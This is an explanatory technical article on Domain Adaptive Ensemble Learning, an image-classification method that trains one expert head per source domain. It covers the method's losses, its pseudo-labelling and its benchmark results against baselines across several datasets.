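# Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning (DAEL)

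## Training on several domains and testing on another

Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning (DAEL) is a method for training image classifiers on several labelled sets of images that differ in style or origin, such as photographs, paintings and clipart, so that they also work on another set, such as sketches. Kaiyang Zhou, Yongxin Yang, Yu Qiao and Tao Xiang published it in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2021. DAEL trains one classifier per set and has the classifiers supervise one another. The same design works with or without unlabelled images of the new kind, whereas researchers had mostly built separate methods for these two situations.

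### Domain shift

Researchers call each such set a domain. *Domain Generalization*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), formally defines a domain as a joint probability distribution over images and labels. Most learning algorithms assume that training and test images come from the same distribution. Domain shift is a difference between the training and test distributions that lowers a model's accuracy.

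*Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports how much accuracy is lost when a network is tested on a domain it wasn't trained on. A network trained on clipart, paintings and photographs of 126 kinds of object classified 44.12% of sketches of the same kinds correctly, while one trained on labelled sketches reached 63.44%. Researchers call the first kind of reference model "source-only", because it uses labels from the training domains alone, and the second the "oracle", because in practice nobody has the labels it needs. A shortage of data does not explain the gap of about 19 points, since the clipart, painting and photograph collections hold about 115,500 images between them and the sketch collection about 24,500. The gap is almost as large when photographs are the test domain (61.54% against 80.47%), but only about 9 points for clipart.

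This can also happen without a change of artistic medium. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros in which a person classifier trained on one image collection, Caltech101, scored 99.6% on that collection and 11.8% on another, LabelMe. Some changes of medium are also worse than others. Zhou, Liu and colleagues note in *Domain Generalization in Vision*, an earlier version of the same survey, that models carry over fairly well from photographs to paintings, because colour and texture matter in both, but poorly from photographs to "quickdraw" images, which are rough doodles from an online drawing game and contain little information besides shape.

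### Two settings

The source domains are the ones with labelled training images, and the target domain is the one the model will be tested on. DAEL works in two settings, which differ in whether the developer has any target images during training.

In domain generalization (DG), the developer has labelled source images but no target images, and the trained model must work on domains it has not seen. The original motive was medical: the data used to sort cells in blood samples are distributed somewhat differently in each patient, and no one can collect the next patient's data in advance. In unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA), the developer also has unlabelled target images. This suits cases where the target is known and its images are easy to collect but expensive to label. UDA is the easier problem because even unlabelled images show what the target looks like, but the resulting model is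 fitted to one target, and a new target requires more training.

DG research has mostly assumed several source domains from the start, because without target images a model has to learn mainly from the variety of its sources. UDA research began with a single source. The multi-source version attracted more attention after *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DomainNet, a dataset of about 0.6 million images in 345 categories and six domains. In both settings, the usual test is to hold out each domain in turn as the target and train on the rest.

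### Basic tools

DAEL and its competitors have the same basic structure. A convolutional neural network, the backbone, turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. A classifier head, which in DAEL is a single layer, turns the features into one score per class, and the softmax function rescales the scores into class probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For a label distribution $p$ and a predicted distribution $q$, the cross-entropy is $H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c$, where $c$ runs over the classes. An ordinary label puts all of $p$ on one class, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

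The remaining tools come from semi-supervised learning, which trains models on datasets where few images have labels. Consistency regularisation assumes that small changes to an image should not change its classification. It randomly alters each image in two ways and penalises the model for any difference between its two predictions, so it needs no labels. Pseudo-labelling treats the model's most probable class as the true label, usually only when the predicted probability is high.

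Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined the two. For each unlabelled image their procedure runs as follows:

- Make a weakly augmented copy: flip the image horizontally half the time and shift it by up to 12.5% in each direction.
- Compute the class probabilities for that copy. If the highest is at least 0.95, its class becomes the pseudo-label; otherwise the image contributes nothing at this step.
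- Make a strongly augmented copy, with heavy distortions such as rotation and shearing, and blank out a patch of it (an operation called Cutout).
- Train the model, by cross-entropy, to predict the pseudo-label on the distorted copy.

With only 250 labelled images, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. Pairing weak and strong copies was essential. When Sohn and colleagues also used strong augmentation for the pseudo-label, training diverged early. When they used weak augmentation for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%. The threshold mattered less, though 0.95 gave the lowest error and a small value lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points. A high threshold discards many images, but a larger share of the remaining pseudo-labels is correct. Because few predictions are confident early in training, the threshold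 also lets unlabelled images enter gradually as the model improves.

DAEL uses this scheme of weak and strong augmentation, along with the threshold of 0.95 for unlabelled target images. The scheme is not guaranteed to work as well in UDA, because a model can be confidently wrong about a style of picture it has no labels for. The labelled and unlabelled images in UDA come from different domains by definition, whereas in most of the FixMatch experiments they came from the same collection.

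### Aligning the domains, and the case against it

The most common approach to domain shift is domain alignment, to which DAEL offers an alternative. Domain alignment trains the backbone so that features look the same whichever domain an image comes from. Some methods penalise a statistical distance between the features of different domains. Adversarial methods train a second network, the domain discriminator, to predict the domain from the features, while training the backbone to make those predictions wrong. The rationale is that if the features contain no information about the domain, a classifier that works on the source domains should also work on the target.

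In UDA, a well-known bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues limits the target error partly by the distance between the source and target distributions, which a developer with unlabelled target images can try to shrink. DG provides no target data, so a method can only align the sources with each other. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues treat it as an open question whether features that are invariant across the sources will stay invariant under a shift absent from all the sources.

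The DAEL paper goes further and calls the approach intrinsically flawed. Diverse sources should prepare a model for a wider range of targets, but the more diverse they are, the less they have in common and the more information is lost in aligning them. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of aeroplanes from five source domains, which seem to share only their shape. A model restricted to what all five share would lose texture, which they consider clearly useful for the target domain, sketches. They also argue that in multi-source UDA, aligning the target with each of several very different sources is difficult and may do harm.

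The aeroplanes are only an illustration, and sketches are perhaps not the best choice for it, since Zhou and colleagues single out shape as the cue that matters in quickdraw. There is better evidence that alignment can reduce accuracy. Peng and colleagues pooled the source domains of DomainNet into one and applied several existing adaptation methods. The source-only model averaged 32.9%. Four alignment methods did worse, despite having the unlabelled target images: DANN scored 32.6%, DAN 32.1%, RTN 31.1% and JAN 29.6%. Such a drop is called negative transfer, although DANN's, unlike JAN's, is smaller than the variation between runs. A fifth method, MCD, which also aligns source and target features but uses the task classifiers to do so, reached 38.5%. These results fit the objection, since they show that crude alignment of mixed sources can hurt accuracy, but they do not show that the loss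 of texture or any other cue was the reason.

### M3SDA, the closest predecessor

The same paper by Peng and colleagues introduced M3SDA, short for "moment matching for multi-source domain adaptation", which appeared at a conference in 2019. In outline it looks a lot like DAEL: all domains share a backbone, and each source domain has its own classifier, trained on that domain's labels. What M3SDA adds is an alignment penalty. With $N$ source domains, $X_i$ for the features of source $i$ and $X_T$ for those of the target, the penalty is

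$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert \mathbb{E}(X_i^k)-\mathbb{E}(X_T^k)\right\rVert_2+\binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left\lVert \mathbb{E}(X_i^k)-\mathbb{E}(X_j^k)\right\rVert_2\right).$$

For $k=1$ the formula compares the average features of two domains, and for $k=2$ the averages of their squares. The left-hand sum pulls each source towards the target. The right-hand sum pulls the sources towards each other, which earlier multi-source methods had neglected. The argument for including it is that the target cannot be close to two sources that lie far apart.

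Matching the features does not guarantee that the same features correspond to the same label in every domain. A variant, M3SDA-β, tries to address this by giving each source a pair of classifiers. All the classifiers first learn to classify the source images. Each pair then learns to disagree on target images while the backbone stays fixed. Finally, the classifiers stay fixed while the backbone learns features that make each pair agree again.

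At test time M3SDA combines the classifiers' outputs using either a plain average or a weighted one, with weights based on how accurate a source-only model from each domain is on the target. Computing that accuracy as described would require target labels, which UDA does not supply. On DomainNet the plain average reached 40.8% accuracy, the weighted version 41.5% and M3SDA-β 42.6%, compared with 32.9% for the source-only model. But with quickdraw as the target, M3SDA-β scored only 6.3%, compared with 13.3% for the source-only model.

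The DAEL paper compares its method mainly with M3SDA-β, which it criticises for using alignment and for combining the classifiers' predictions only after training. Because M3SDA's training objective doesn't depend on the combined prediction, the classifiers aren't trained to make up for each other's weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues keep the architecture, drop the alignment penalty, and train the combined prediction directly.

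### Authorship and place in the literature

The first version of the paper appeared on arXiv in March 2020 and the third on 8 September 2021. The journal version, *Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning* (2021), by Zhou, Yang and colleagues, is dated 17 September 2021 and is on pages 8008 to 8018 of volume 30. The preprint lists Zhou, Yang and Xiang at the University of Surrey in the United Kingdom, with Xiang also at the Samsung AI Center in Cambridge, and Qiao at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhou completed a doctorate at Surrey under Xiang and then, according to his website, held a postdoctoral post at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. He is now an assistant professor of computer science at Hong Kong Baptist University, where he works on understanding long videos, according to his profile in HKBU's *Meet Our Rising Stars*. The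 code for DAEL grew into Dassl, a public toolbox for research on training and testing across domains.

The DG survey, which Zhou wrote with Qiao, Xiang and two colleagues from Singapore, classifies DAEL as ensemble learning, in a subgroup called "domain-specific neural networks". Methods in this subgroup need to know which domain each training image belongs to, so they apply only where there are several sources. The survey cites DAEL for sharing layers between domains, where an older approach trains a separate network for each, and for averaging the classifiers with equal weights, where other methods give more weight to the sources that most resemble the test image. The survey describes the shared part as "some shallow layers", but DAEL's domains share the whole backbone and differ only in the last layer. The ensemble label also describes little of DAEL's training, which treats a source domain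 as a stand-in for the target. This is closer to the idea behind meta-learning, another of the survey's categories, in which a model trains on simulated domain shift, although DAEL does so without the separate training episodes of such methods.

A DAEL model has a shared backbone and one classifier head, or "expert", for each source domain, and it classifies a new image by averaging the experts' class probabilities. Training treats each source domain in turn as the unseen target, and the average of the other experts' predictions is trained to match the prediction of that domain's own expert. If unlabelled target images are available, the average of all the experts' predictions is also trained to match the most confident expert's pseudo-label for each image.

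## How the experts teach one another on labelled source images

### Two losses

With $K$ source domains, a DAEL model has $K$ heads on one backbone. Here $E_i(x)$ denotes the class probabilities that head $i$ gives for image $x$, and $D_i$ denotes the labelled images of domain $i$. As in FixMatch, each training image has a weakly augmented copy $a(x)$ and a strongly augmented copy $A(x)$.

The first loss turns each head into an expert on its own domain. It is the ordinary cross-entropy $H$ between the label $y$ and the head's prediction, averaged over the domains:

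$$\mathcal{L}_{ce}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[H\big(y,\,E_i(a(x))\big)\big].$$

If training used only this loss, the result would be $K$ classifiers that share features but otherwise ignore each other. The second loss, the consistency loss, connects them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cr}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\Big[\Big\lVert E_i(a(x))-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}E_j(A(x))\Big\rVert^2\Big].$$

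Suppose the sources are photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the image is a photograph of a horse. The computation goes as follows:

- The photograph head receives the weak copy and outputs, say, a probability of 0.9 for "horse".
- The painting and cartoon heads receive the strong copy, and the procedure averages their two predictions.
- The loss is the squared distance between this average and the photograph head's prediction.
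- The gradient flows back only through the average, so it changes the painting head, the cartoon head and the backbone. The photograph head's output serves as a fixed target. Otherwise training could also reduce the loss by making the expert's prediction worse.

Zhou and colleagues chose the squared distance over the KL divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, because it gave slightly higher accuracy. In DG the total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{ce}+\mathcal{L}_{cr}$, with no weight to tune between the two terms. Each head is a teacher on its own domain and a student on the others, which resembles knowledge distillation, where one network learns to reproduce another's outputs.

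At test time the model averages all $K$ heads with equal weights:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}E_i(x).$$

The consistency loss prepares the heads for this step by training an average of them on a domain where none of them has a label loss. It only approximates the step, because an expert has learned the labels of its own training images. Its predictions on those images will usually be close to the labels, and the loss on the average passes that information to the other heads. Every head therefore learns something from every source domain, and the pseudo-target domain soon stops resembling an unseen one. Strong augmentation, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a way to mimic unseen domains, partly makes up for this.

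### Why the loss applies to the average

A simpler design would pull each non-expert separately towards the expert's prediction. Zhou and colleagues compare the two by their gradients. For $M$ heads with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$, average $\bar p$ and target $p^*$, the gradients with respect to one head's output are

$$\text{collaborative: }\ \frac{2}{M}(\bar p-p^*),\qquad \text{individual: }\ \frac{2}{M}(p_i-p^*).$$

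In the collaborative version, each head's update depends on the other heads' predictions. Zhou and colleagues argue that this helps the heads use complementary information.

An identity from research on ensembles makes the difference clearer:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\lVert p_i-p^*\rVert^2=\lVert\bar p-p^*\rVert^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\lVert p_i-\bar p\rVert^2.$$

The mean individual error equals the error of the average plus the spread of the heads around it. Individual training penalises both terms, while collaborative training penalises only the error of the average. Take a target of (0.9, 0.1) and two heads that predict (1.0, 0.0) and (0.8, 0.2). Their average is exactly right, so the collaborative loss is 0 and collaborative training would not change the predictions. Each head is off by 0.1 in both entries, so the mean individual loss is 0.02, all of it from spread, and individual training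 would move both heads to (0.9, 0.1).

The collaborative gradient is the same for every head in the average, so it can push a head away from the target. Suppose the target probability for "horse" in a two-class problem is 0.9 and the heads predict 0.95 and 0.55. Their average, 0.75, is too low, so the loss pushes both predictions up, including the one that is already too high. The gradient then passes through each head's softmax, which scales it by $p(1-p)$ when there are two classes, so the push on the uncertain head's scores is about five times as strong.

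The gradient argument is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the shared gradient contains only the error of the average and doesn't indicate which head should learn what. It allows the heads to differ, but any useful difference has to come from elsewhere, mainly from their separate label losses. The distinction also depends on the number of source domains. With two, there is only one non-expert, so the two designs are the same. With three, as in DAEL's main DG experiments, the average covers only two heads.

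### Learner collusion

Letting ensemble members disagree can also reduce accuracy. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles trained on the loss of their average prediction ("joint" training) with ensembles whose members each trained on their own loss ("independent" training). On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, joint training was 4 to 14 points less accurate for all eight network designs tested. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 62.74% accuracy with joint training and 68.10% with independent training.

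Jeffares and colleagues argue that jointly trained members can shift their predictions in opposite directions without changing the average, which makes the ensemble look diverse without helping it on new data. They tested this on four regression datasets. The spread between members increased sharply under joint training, and subtracting each member's constant offset typically removed about half of it. Dropping a few members at test time also hurt these ensembles much more than independently trained ones, because the remaining members no longer cancelled each other's errors.

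DAEL's consistency loss is a form of joint training, so the objection applies in principle. Each expert's label loss is probably a partial safeguard, because a head that always overstated "horse" would increase its label loss on its own domain. This rules out the simplest form of collusion, a constant offset. Jeffares and colleagues trained on mixtures of the two losses and found that collusion typically appeared only as the joint loss approached full weight. DAEL weights the two losses equally, which looks like a safe mixture.

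But the analogy is imperfect, because every member of their mixtures had an individual loss on every example, while DAEL's painting and cartoon heads have none on photographs. Those heads could in theory develop offsetting errors that occur only on photographs. The backbone's features may well reveal which domain an image comes from, since DAEL does nothing to remove that information.

A confident expert leaves less room for this, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If the target is 0.98 and two heads average exactly 0.98, neither can be below 0.96. Confident targets can't be a complete defence either, because joint training still did badly in the ImageNet experiment, where the classifiers trained on ordinary labels, which set the target at 1.

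The best evidence on whether the experts collude comes from miniDomainNet, Zhou and colleagues' reduced version of DomainNet, on which they measured the accuracy of each expert alone. With only the label loss, the experts were individually weak and differed widely. Adding the consistency loss made each expert significantly more accurate, reduced the differences between them, and improved the ensemble. Colluding experts should have a good average on the training data but be poor individually, so the experts do not seem to have colluded much on this dataset, even if the loss allows it.

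### Tests of the two design choices

Zhou and colleagues also tested their choices of collaborative training and target. They ran these tests, and the diagnosis of individual experts, as part of their adaptation experiments on miniDomainNet and Digit-5, a group of five digit-recognition datasets. They did not repeat the tests on the two DG datasets.

On Digit-5, collaborative training scored 96.47% and individual training scored 93.07%. On miniDomainNet, the scores were 61.73% and 60.20%. The collaborative scores are for the complete method, which also learns from unlabelled target images. Zhou and colleagues do not specify whether the individual version changed the consistency loss, the loss on target images or both. The comparison therefore supports training the average in general, but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from training on source images.

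The second test replaced the expert's prediction in the consistency loss with the true label. Accuracy fell from 91.04% to 90.84% on Digit-5 and from 56.35% to 56.11% on miniDomainNet. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the expert's softer probabilities, which contain information about how classes resemble each other. That is plausible, but the gap is only about 0.2 points, and variation between runs of the complete method reached 0.8 points in some domains. It is safer to conclude that using the expert's prediction or the label as the target makes little difference. The experts' role as teachers may then matter less than training the average of the other heads on a domain that their own label losses don't cover.

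These scores are far below those of the complete method, so the second test presumably left out the loss on target images. If so, source-side training alone raised accuracy from the source-only model's 87.75% to 91.04% on Digit-5, and from 54.76% to 56.35% on miniDomainNet. Strong augmentation by itself raised the source-only model to 55.12% on miniDomainNet, so the rest of DAEL's source-side design would account for about 1.2 points.

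### Results without target images

For DG, Zhou and colleagues used two datasets with four domains each. PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes, such as dog, guitar and house. Office-Home has about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of office and household objects. As usual, they held out each domain in turn. They trained a ResNet-18 backbone, a fairly small standard network, for 40 epochs with ten images per source in each batch.

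The baseline is plain training, which pools all source images and trains one classifier with cross-entropy. It is also called "vanilla" training or empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and test domain | Plain training | DAEL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: Art Painting | 77.0 | 84.6 | +7.6 |
| PACS: Cartoon | 75.9 | 74.4 | −1.5 |
| PACS: Photo | 96.0 | 95.6 | −0.4 |
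| PACS: Sketch | 69.2 | 78.9 | +9.7 |
| **PACS average** | 79.5 | 83.4 | +3.9 |
| Office-Home: Artistic | 58.9 | 59.4 | +0.5 |
| Office-Home: Clipart | 49.4 | 55.1 | +5.7 |
| Office-Home: Product | 74.3 | 74.0 | −0.3 |
| Office-Home: Real World | 76.2 | 75.7 | −0.5 |
| **Office-Home average** | 64.7 | 66.1 | +1.4 |

DAEL had the highest average of the methods compared on both datasets, but the gains are uneven. Clipart accounts for the whole improvement on Office-Home, and Sketch and Art Painting for the whole improvement on PACS. DAEL's accuracy fell on four of the eight domains. Three of these losses are half a point or less and may be noise, since Zhou and colleagues give no spread between runs for the DG results. The loss on Cartoon is harder to dismiss, because six of the seven other methods, including plain training, did better there. The best of them, DMG, reached 80.4%.

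The comparison also leaves out a close competitor. *Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation* (2020), by three of DAEL's four authors and Timothy Hospedales, introduced a method that trains a network to generate images from new domains. It beat every alignment method by at least 3.7 points on average. The best alignment method scored 79.4% on PACS, so the image-generation method scored roughly 83.1%, and DAEL probably led it by only a few tenths of a point.

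Another problem with the baselines is that it is unclear whether DAEL's DG competitors trained on strongly augmented images, as DAEL did. The PACS scores for plain training and three of the other methods are identical to those in *Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation*, so Zhou and colleagues evidently reused them. Those runs predate DAEL and probably did not include its augmentation scheme. The only control for augmentation is in the adaptation experiments on miniDomainNet, where strong augmentation alone raised the source-only model's score by 3.9 points on sketches and lowered it by 2.7 points on photographs. Both changes are in the same direction as DAEL's on PACS, so augmentation might explain a good part of the large gain on Sketch.

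### How strong is plain training?

The quality of the baseline matters a lot in this field. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test bed called DomainBed and used it to compare plain training with eight DG methods on seven datasets under identical conditions. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. No method beat the average accuracy of plain training by more than one point. When they chose the settings using held-out source images, plain training averaged 67.0% and the best method, an alignment method called CORAL, averaged 67.2%.

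Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that plain training did so well because they gave it a larger network (ResNet-50), strong augmentation and careful tuning. They add that this does not refute earlier work, since other methods might also improve with the same changes. DAEL was not among the eight, and scores from ResNet-50 can't be compared with its ResNet-18 results. But the study does show gaps in DAEL's DG comparison, whose baseline had a small network and probably weaker augmentation. Zhou and colleagues also report no search over the baseline's settings and don't explain how they chose DAEL's own. The way settings are chosen can affect scores too. On PACS, DomainBed's plain training rose from 85.7% to 87.1% when its settings were chosen using images from the test domain.

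Later studies mostly confirm that older methods add little. A rerun in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reduced CORAL's lead on Office-Home to 0.2 points, from 2.2 in earlier published results. In *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2025) list thirteen earlier methods alongside plain training, and only one beat it on PACS. Their own method scored 87.8% against plain training's 85.5%, but it is a new optimiser (a rule for updating the network's weights) applied to plain training's loss. *ERM++* (2023) also raised the baseline by improving the plain training procedure.

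The pattern extends beyond still images, though less consistently. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations such as video and sound, and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains. In their results for diagnosing motor faults, however, the best method scored 78.23%, compared with 69.90% for plain training.

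Some recent methods have a clear lead on the standard image datasets. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, gave all methods the same level of augmentation and the same pre-trained network. Their method, which pulls together the features of same-class images from different domains, reached 73.5% on Office-Home with ResNet-50, compared with 67.6% for plain training. With ResNet-18, plain training scored 60.2% in their tests, whereas Zhou and colleagues had reported 64.7% on the same dataset with the same type of network. The two baselines differ by 4.5 points, about three times DAEL's gain on Office-Home, so ranking DAEL against newer methods by their published scores would mean little.

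Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, offer a theoretical reason why plain training is so hard to beat. On the usual image datasets, one classifier can do well in every domain because a horse has the same label in a photograph as in a painting. They prove that information about the domain cannot lower the best achievable error if the best classifier is the same with or without it. This result concerns the best possible classifier, so DAEL could still learn a better classifier than plain training does from limited data.

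Sometimes the correct label for the same input depends on the domain, as when two groups of readers disagree about which sentences are offensive. Zhu and colleagues prove that in such cases a classifier without domain information can be strictly worse than one that has it. This limit applies to DAEL, which uses domain labels in training but averages its heads with equal weights at test time, whatever the domain. Its consistency loss would also suit such data poorly, because it would train each group's head, through the average, towards the other groups' answers.

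## How DAEL learns from unlabelled target images

The consistency loss requires an expert head as the teacher. No head is an expert on the target domain, so DAEL uses the most confident head as the teacher for unlabelled target images.

### The target loss

The code for the method, *dael.py*, processes each target image as follows:

- Every head predicts class probabilities for the weakly augmented copy. No gradient flows back through these predictions.
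- The code finds the highest probability that any head gives to any class. That class becomes the pseudo-label.
- If the probability is below 0.95, the image contributes nothing at this step.
- Otherwise, all the heads predict on the strongly augmented copy, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and the average of their predictions.

Write $D_t$ for the unlabelled target images, $q(x)$ for the highest probability that any head gives on the weak copy, $\hat y(x)$ for the corresponding class, and $\epsilon$ for the threshold of 0.95. The target loss is then

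$$\mathcal{L}_{u}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_t}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big(q(x)\ge\epsilon\big)\,H\Big(\hat y(x),\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}E_i(A(x))\Big)\Big],$$

where the factor $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is FixMatch's procedure with several heads in place of one. Unlike the consistency loss, the target loss averages every head, including the one that supplied the label, and keeps only the winning class instead of the full set of probabilities.

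The full objective adds the target loss to the two source losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{ce}+\mathcal{L}_{cr}+\lambda_u\mathcal{L}_{u}.$$

Zhou and colleagues set the weight $\lambda_u$ to 0.5 on all three adaptation datasets. Accuracy rose steeply as they increased the weight from 0 to 0.5, then stayed fairly stable up to 1. This stability is useful because a developer without target labels cannot tune the weight by measuring target accuracy.

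The threshold also affects how much the target images influence training. The code divides the target loss by the number of all target images in the batch, including the rejected ones, so the loss has more weight when more images pass. If a fifth of the images pass, it has a fifth of the weight it would have if they all passed.

### One confident expert or the average

Suppose three experts give "dog" probabilities of 0.97, 0.30 and 0.35 for the weak copy. The highest is above the 0.95 threshold, so DAEL accepts "dog" as the label. Applying the threshold to the average, 0.54, would have rejected the image.

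If the heads give the same probabilities for the strong copy, the loss is $-\ln 0.54$, or about 0.62. The gradient update raises the probability of "dog" in all three heads. Because of the softmax, the two less confident heads again receive larger gradients, seven to eight times that of the confident head, so the confident head in effect trains the other two.

At any point in training, DAEL's rule accepts every image that a threshold on the average would accept, and usually more, because an average can never exceed the largest number in it. The two rules assign the same label to the images they both accept, because with three heads an average of 0.95 requires at least 0.85 from each. So the choice of rule only matters for the extra images, where at least one head is less confident or predicts a different class.

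Those extra labels helped on balance. On miniDomainNet, DAEL scored 61.73% with its own rule and 60.16% when the pseudo-labels came from the experts' average prediction. On Digit-5, the scores were 96.47% and 95.86%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that averaging flattens the probabilities when experts disagree, so correct labels fall below the confidence threshold.

One overconfident expert can set the training label even when the others agree on a different class. If the first expert gives "dog" 0.97 while the other two each give "wolf" 0.90, the ensemble predicts "wolf", with an average of about 0.6, but DAEL would still train all three heads towards "dog". Zhou and colleagues show an example in which one expert mistakes a bear for a dog while the other two classify it correctly. Averaging corrects this error at test time, but during training the mistaken expert would set the label if it were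 the most confident and passed the threshold.

Having more experts also raises the chance that one of them passes the threshold with a wrong label. DAEL has three experts on miniDomainNet, four on Digit-5 and five on DomainNet. Zhou and colleagues compared the two rules only on miniDomainNet and Digit-5, and do not report how many of the accepted labels were correct.

### Results on three datasets

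In Digit-5, MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, MNIST-M has MNIST digits on complex backgrounds, SVHN has blurred and cluttered house numbers from street photographs, and SYN has synthetic digits. DomainNet's six domains are clipart, infographics, paintings, quickdraw, photographs ("Real") and sketches. miniDomainNet has the same domains except infographics and quickdraw.

Zhou and colleagues used a small five-layer network for the digits, a ResNet-101 for DomainNet and a ResNet-18 for miniDomainNet. They averaged three runs for each target domain. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

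| Dataset | Source-only | Best earlier method | DAEL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit-5 | 87.75 | 92.96 (M3SDA) | 96.47 | 97.00 |
| DomainNet | 32.9 | 46.5 (CMSS) | 48.7 | 63.0 |
| miniDomainNet | 54.76 | 55.52 (MME) | 61.73 | 69.26 |

DAEL had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets. On Digit-5, most of its lead over M3SDA came from the target MNIST-M, where it scored 93.77% against 82.15%. It also led by 4 points on SVHN. MNIST and USPS left almost no room for improvement, since M3SDA was already above 98% on both.

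The miniDomainNet results are the most favourable to DAEL. Three of the five earlier methods scored lower on average than the source-only model, and all five did worse than it on paintings. This is further evidence that adaptation can hurt performance when the sources differ a lot. DAEL improved on the source-only model in all four domains, with gains from 4.6 points on photographs to 11.6 points on sketches.

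The DomainNet results are more mixed:

| Target domain | Source-only | CMSS | DAEL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 47.6 | 64.2 | 70.8 | 69.3 |
| Infograph | 13.0 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 34.5 |
| Painting | 38.1 | 53.6 | 57.4 | 66.3 |
| Quickdraw | 13.3 | 16.0 | 12.2 | 66.8 |
| Real | 51.9 | 63.4 | 65.0 | 80.1 |
| Sketch | 33.7 | 53.8 | 60.6 | 60.7 |

CMSS, which learns which source images are most useful for the target, did better than DAEL on infographics and quickdraw. On quickdraw, DAEL also fell slightly below the source-only model, so the unlabelled doodles did not help. The oracle reached 66.8%, which means the network can learn to recognise doodles when it has the right labels. Wrong pseudo-labels are a likely cause. A model that starts out right about one doodle in eight probably makes many confident mistakes, and the target loss then trains every head to repeat them. Zhou and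 colleagues do not discuss DAEL's weaker results on either domain. They tested DAEL's components on miniDomainNet, which leaves out both domains, so those tests do not cover the cases where DAEL did worst.

DAEL beat the oracle on clipart, and by 0.2 points on SVHN, so the oracle is not a strict upper limit. The oracle trains only on labelled target images, while DAEL lacks those labels but uses the source images and heavy augmentation. For DomainNet, Zhou and colleagues took the oracle and source-only scores from Peng and colleagues' M3SDA paper, and other baseline scores from the original papers where these existed. They ran the remaining methods only where code was available. DAEL's 2.2-point lead over CMSS may therefore partly reflect differences in training set-up.

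### Which component earns the gain

Zhou and colleagues tested DAEL by changing one part at a time. The table collects these tests, including the comparison with individual training from their study of how the heads learn.

| Version | Digit-5 | miniDomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Complete DAEL | 96.47 | 61.73 |
| Pseudo-label from the average | 95.86 | 60.16 |
| Single classifier instead of experts | 95.02 | 60.09 |
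| Heads trained individually | 93.07 | 60.20 |
| No target loss | 91.04 | 56.35 |
| Source-only | 87.75 | 54.76 |

The scores of 91.04% and 56.35% were probably obtained without the target loss. If so, that loss adds about 5.4 points on each dataset, more than any other component. The experts add about 1.5 points.

Most of DAEL's advantage over earlier adaptation methods seems to come from FixMatch-style pseudo-labelling. With a single classifier instead of an ensemble, DAEL is close to FixMatch applied to pooled source domains, and it still beat the best earlier method by 2.1 points on Digit-5 and 4.6 points on miniDomainNet. Those margins are more than half of the full method's lead on Digit-5 and about three quarters of its lead on miniDomainNet. Zhou and colleagues conclude from this test that learning an ensemble is "essential", which is too strong a word for these results.

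How much the experts help also depends on how the method uses them. On miniDomainNet, three experts did no better than one classifier when their pseudo-labels were averaged or when they were trained individually. On Digit-5, individually trained experts scored 2 points lower than one classifier. Multiple experts seem to give their full benefit only when the most confident one provides the pseudo-label and the training loss is applied to their average prediction. However, the differences on miniDomainNet are small, and scores vary between runs.

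DAEL's accuracy depends heavily on how each copy of the target image is augmented. When Zhou and colleagues took the pseudo-label from the strong copy and trained the heads on the weak one, accuracy on miniDomainNet fell from 61.73% to 54.32%, slightly below the source-only model. With strong augmentation applied to both copies, it was 58.05%. They explain that the teacher needs a clear image to give accurate labels, while distorting the students' image keeps them from overfitting to the labels' errors. They do not report results with weak augmentation applied to both copies, which would have measured the value of strong augmentation most directly.

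Adding strong augmentation to earlier methods does not bring them up to DAEL's accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on miniDomainNet, M3SDA rose from 55.03% to 56.52% and MME stayed at about 55.5%. DAEL still led the improved M3SDA by 5.2 points. Its lead was about 9 points on photographs but only 1.4 on sketches, where augmentation had raised M3SDA from 49.21% to 54.29%.

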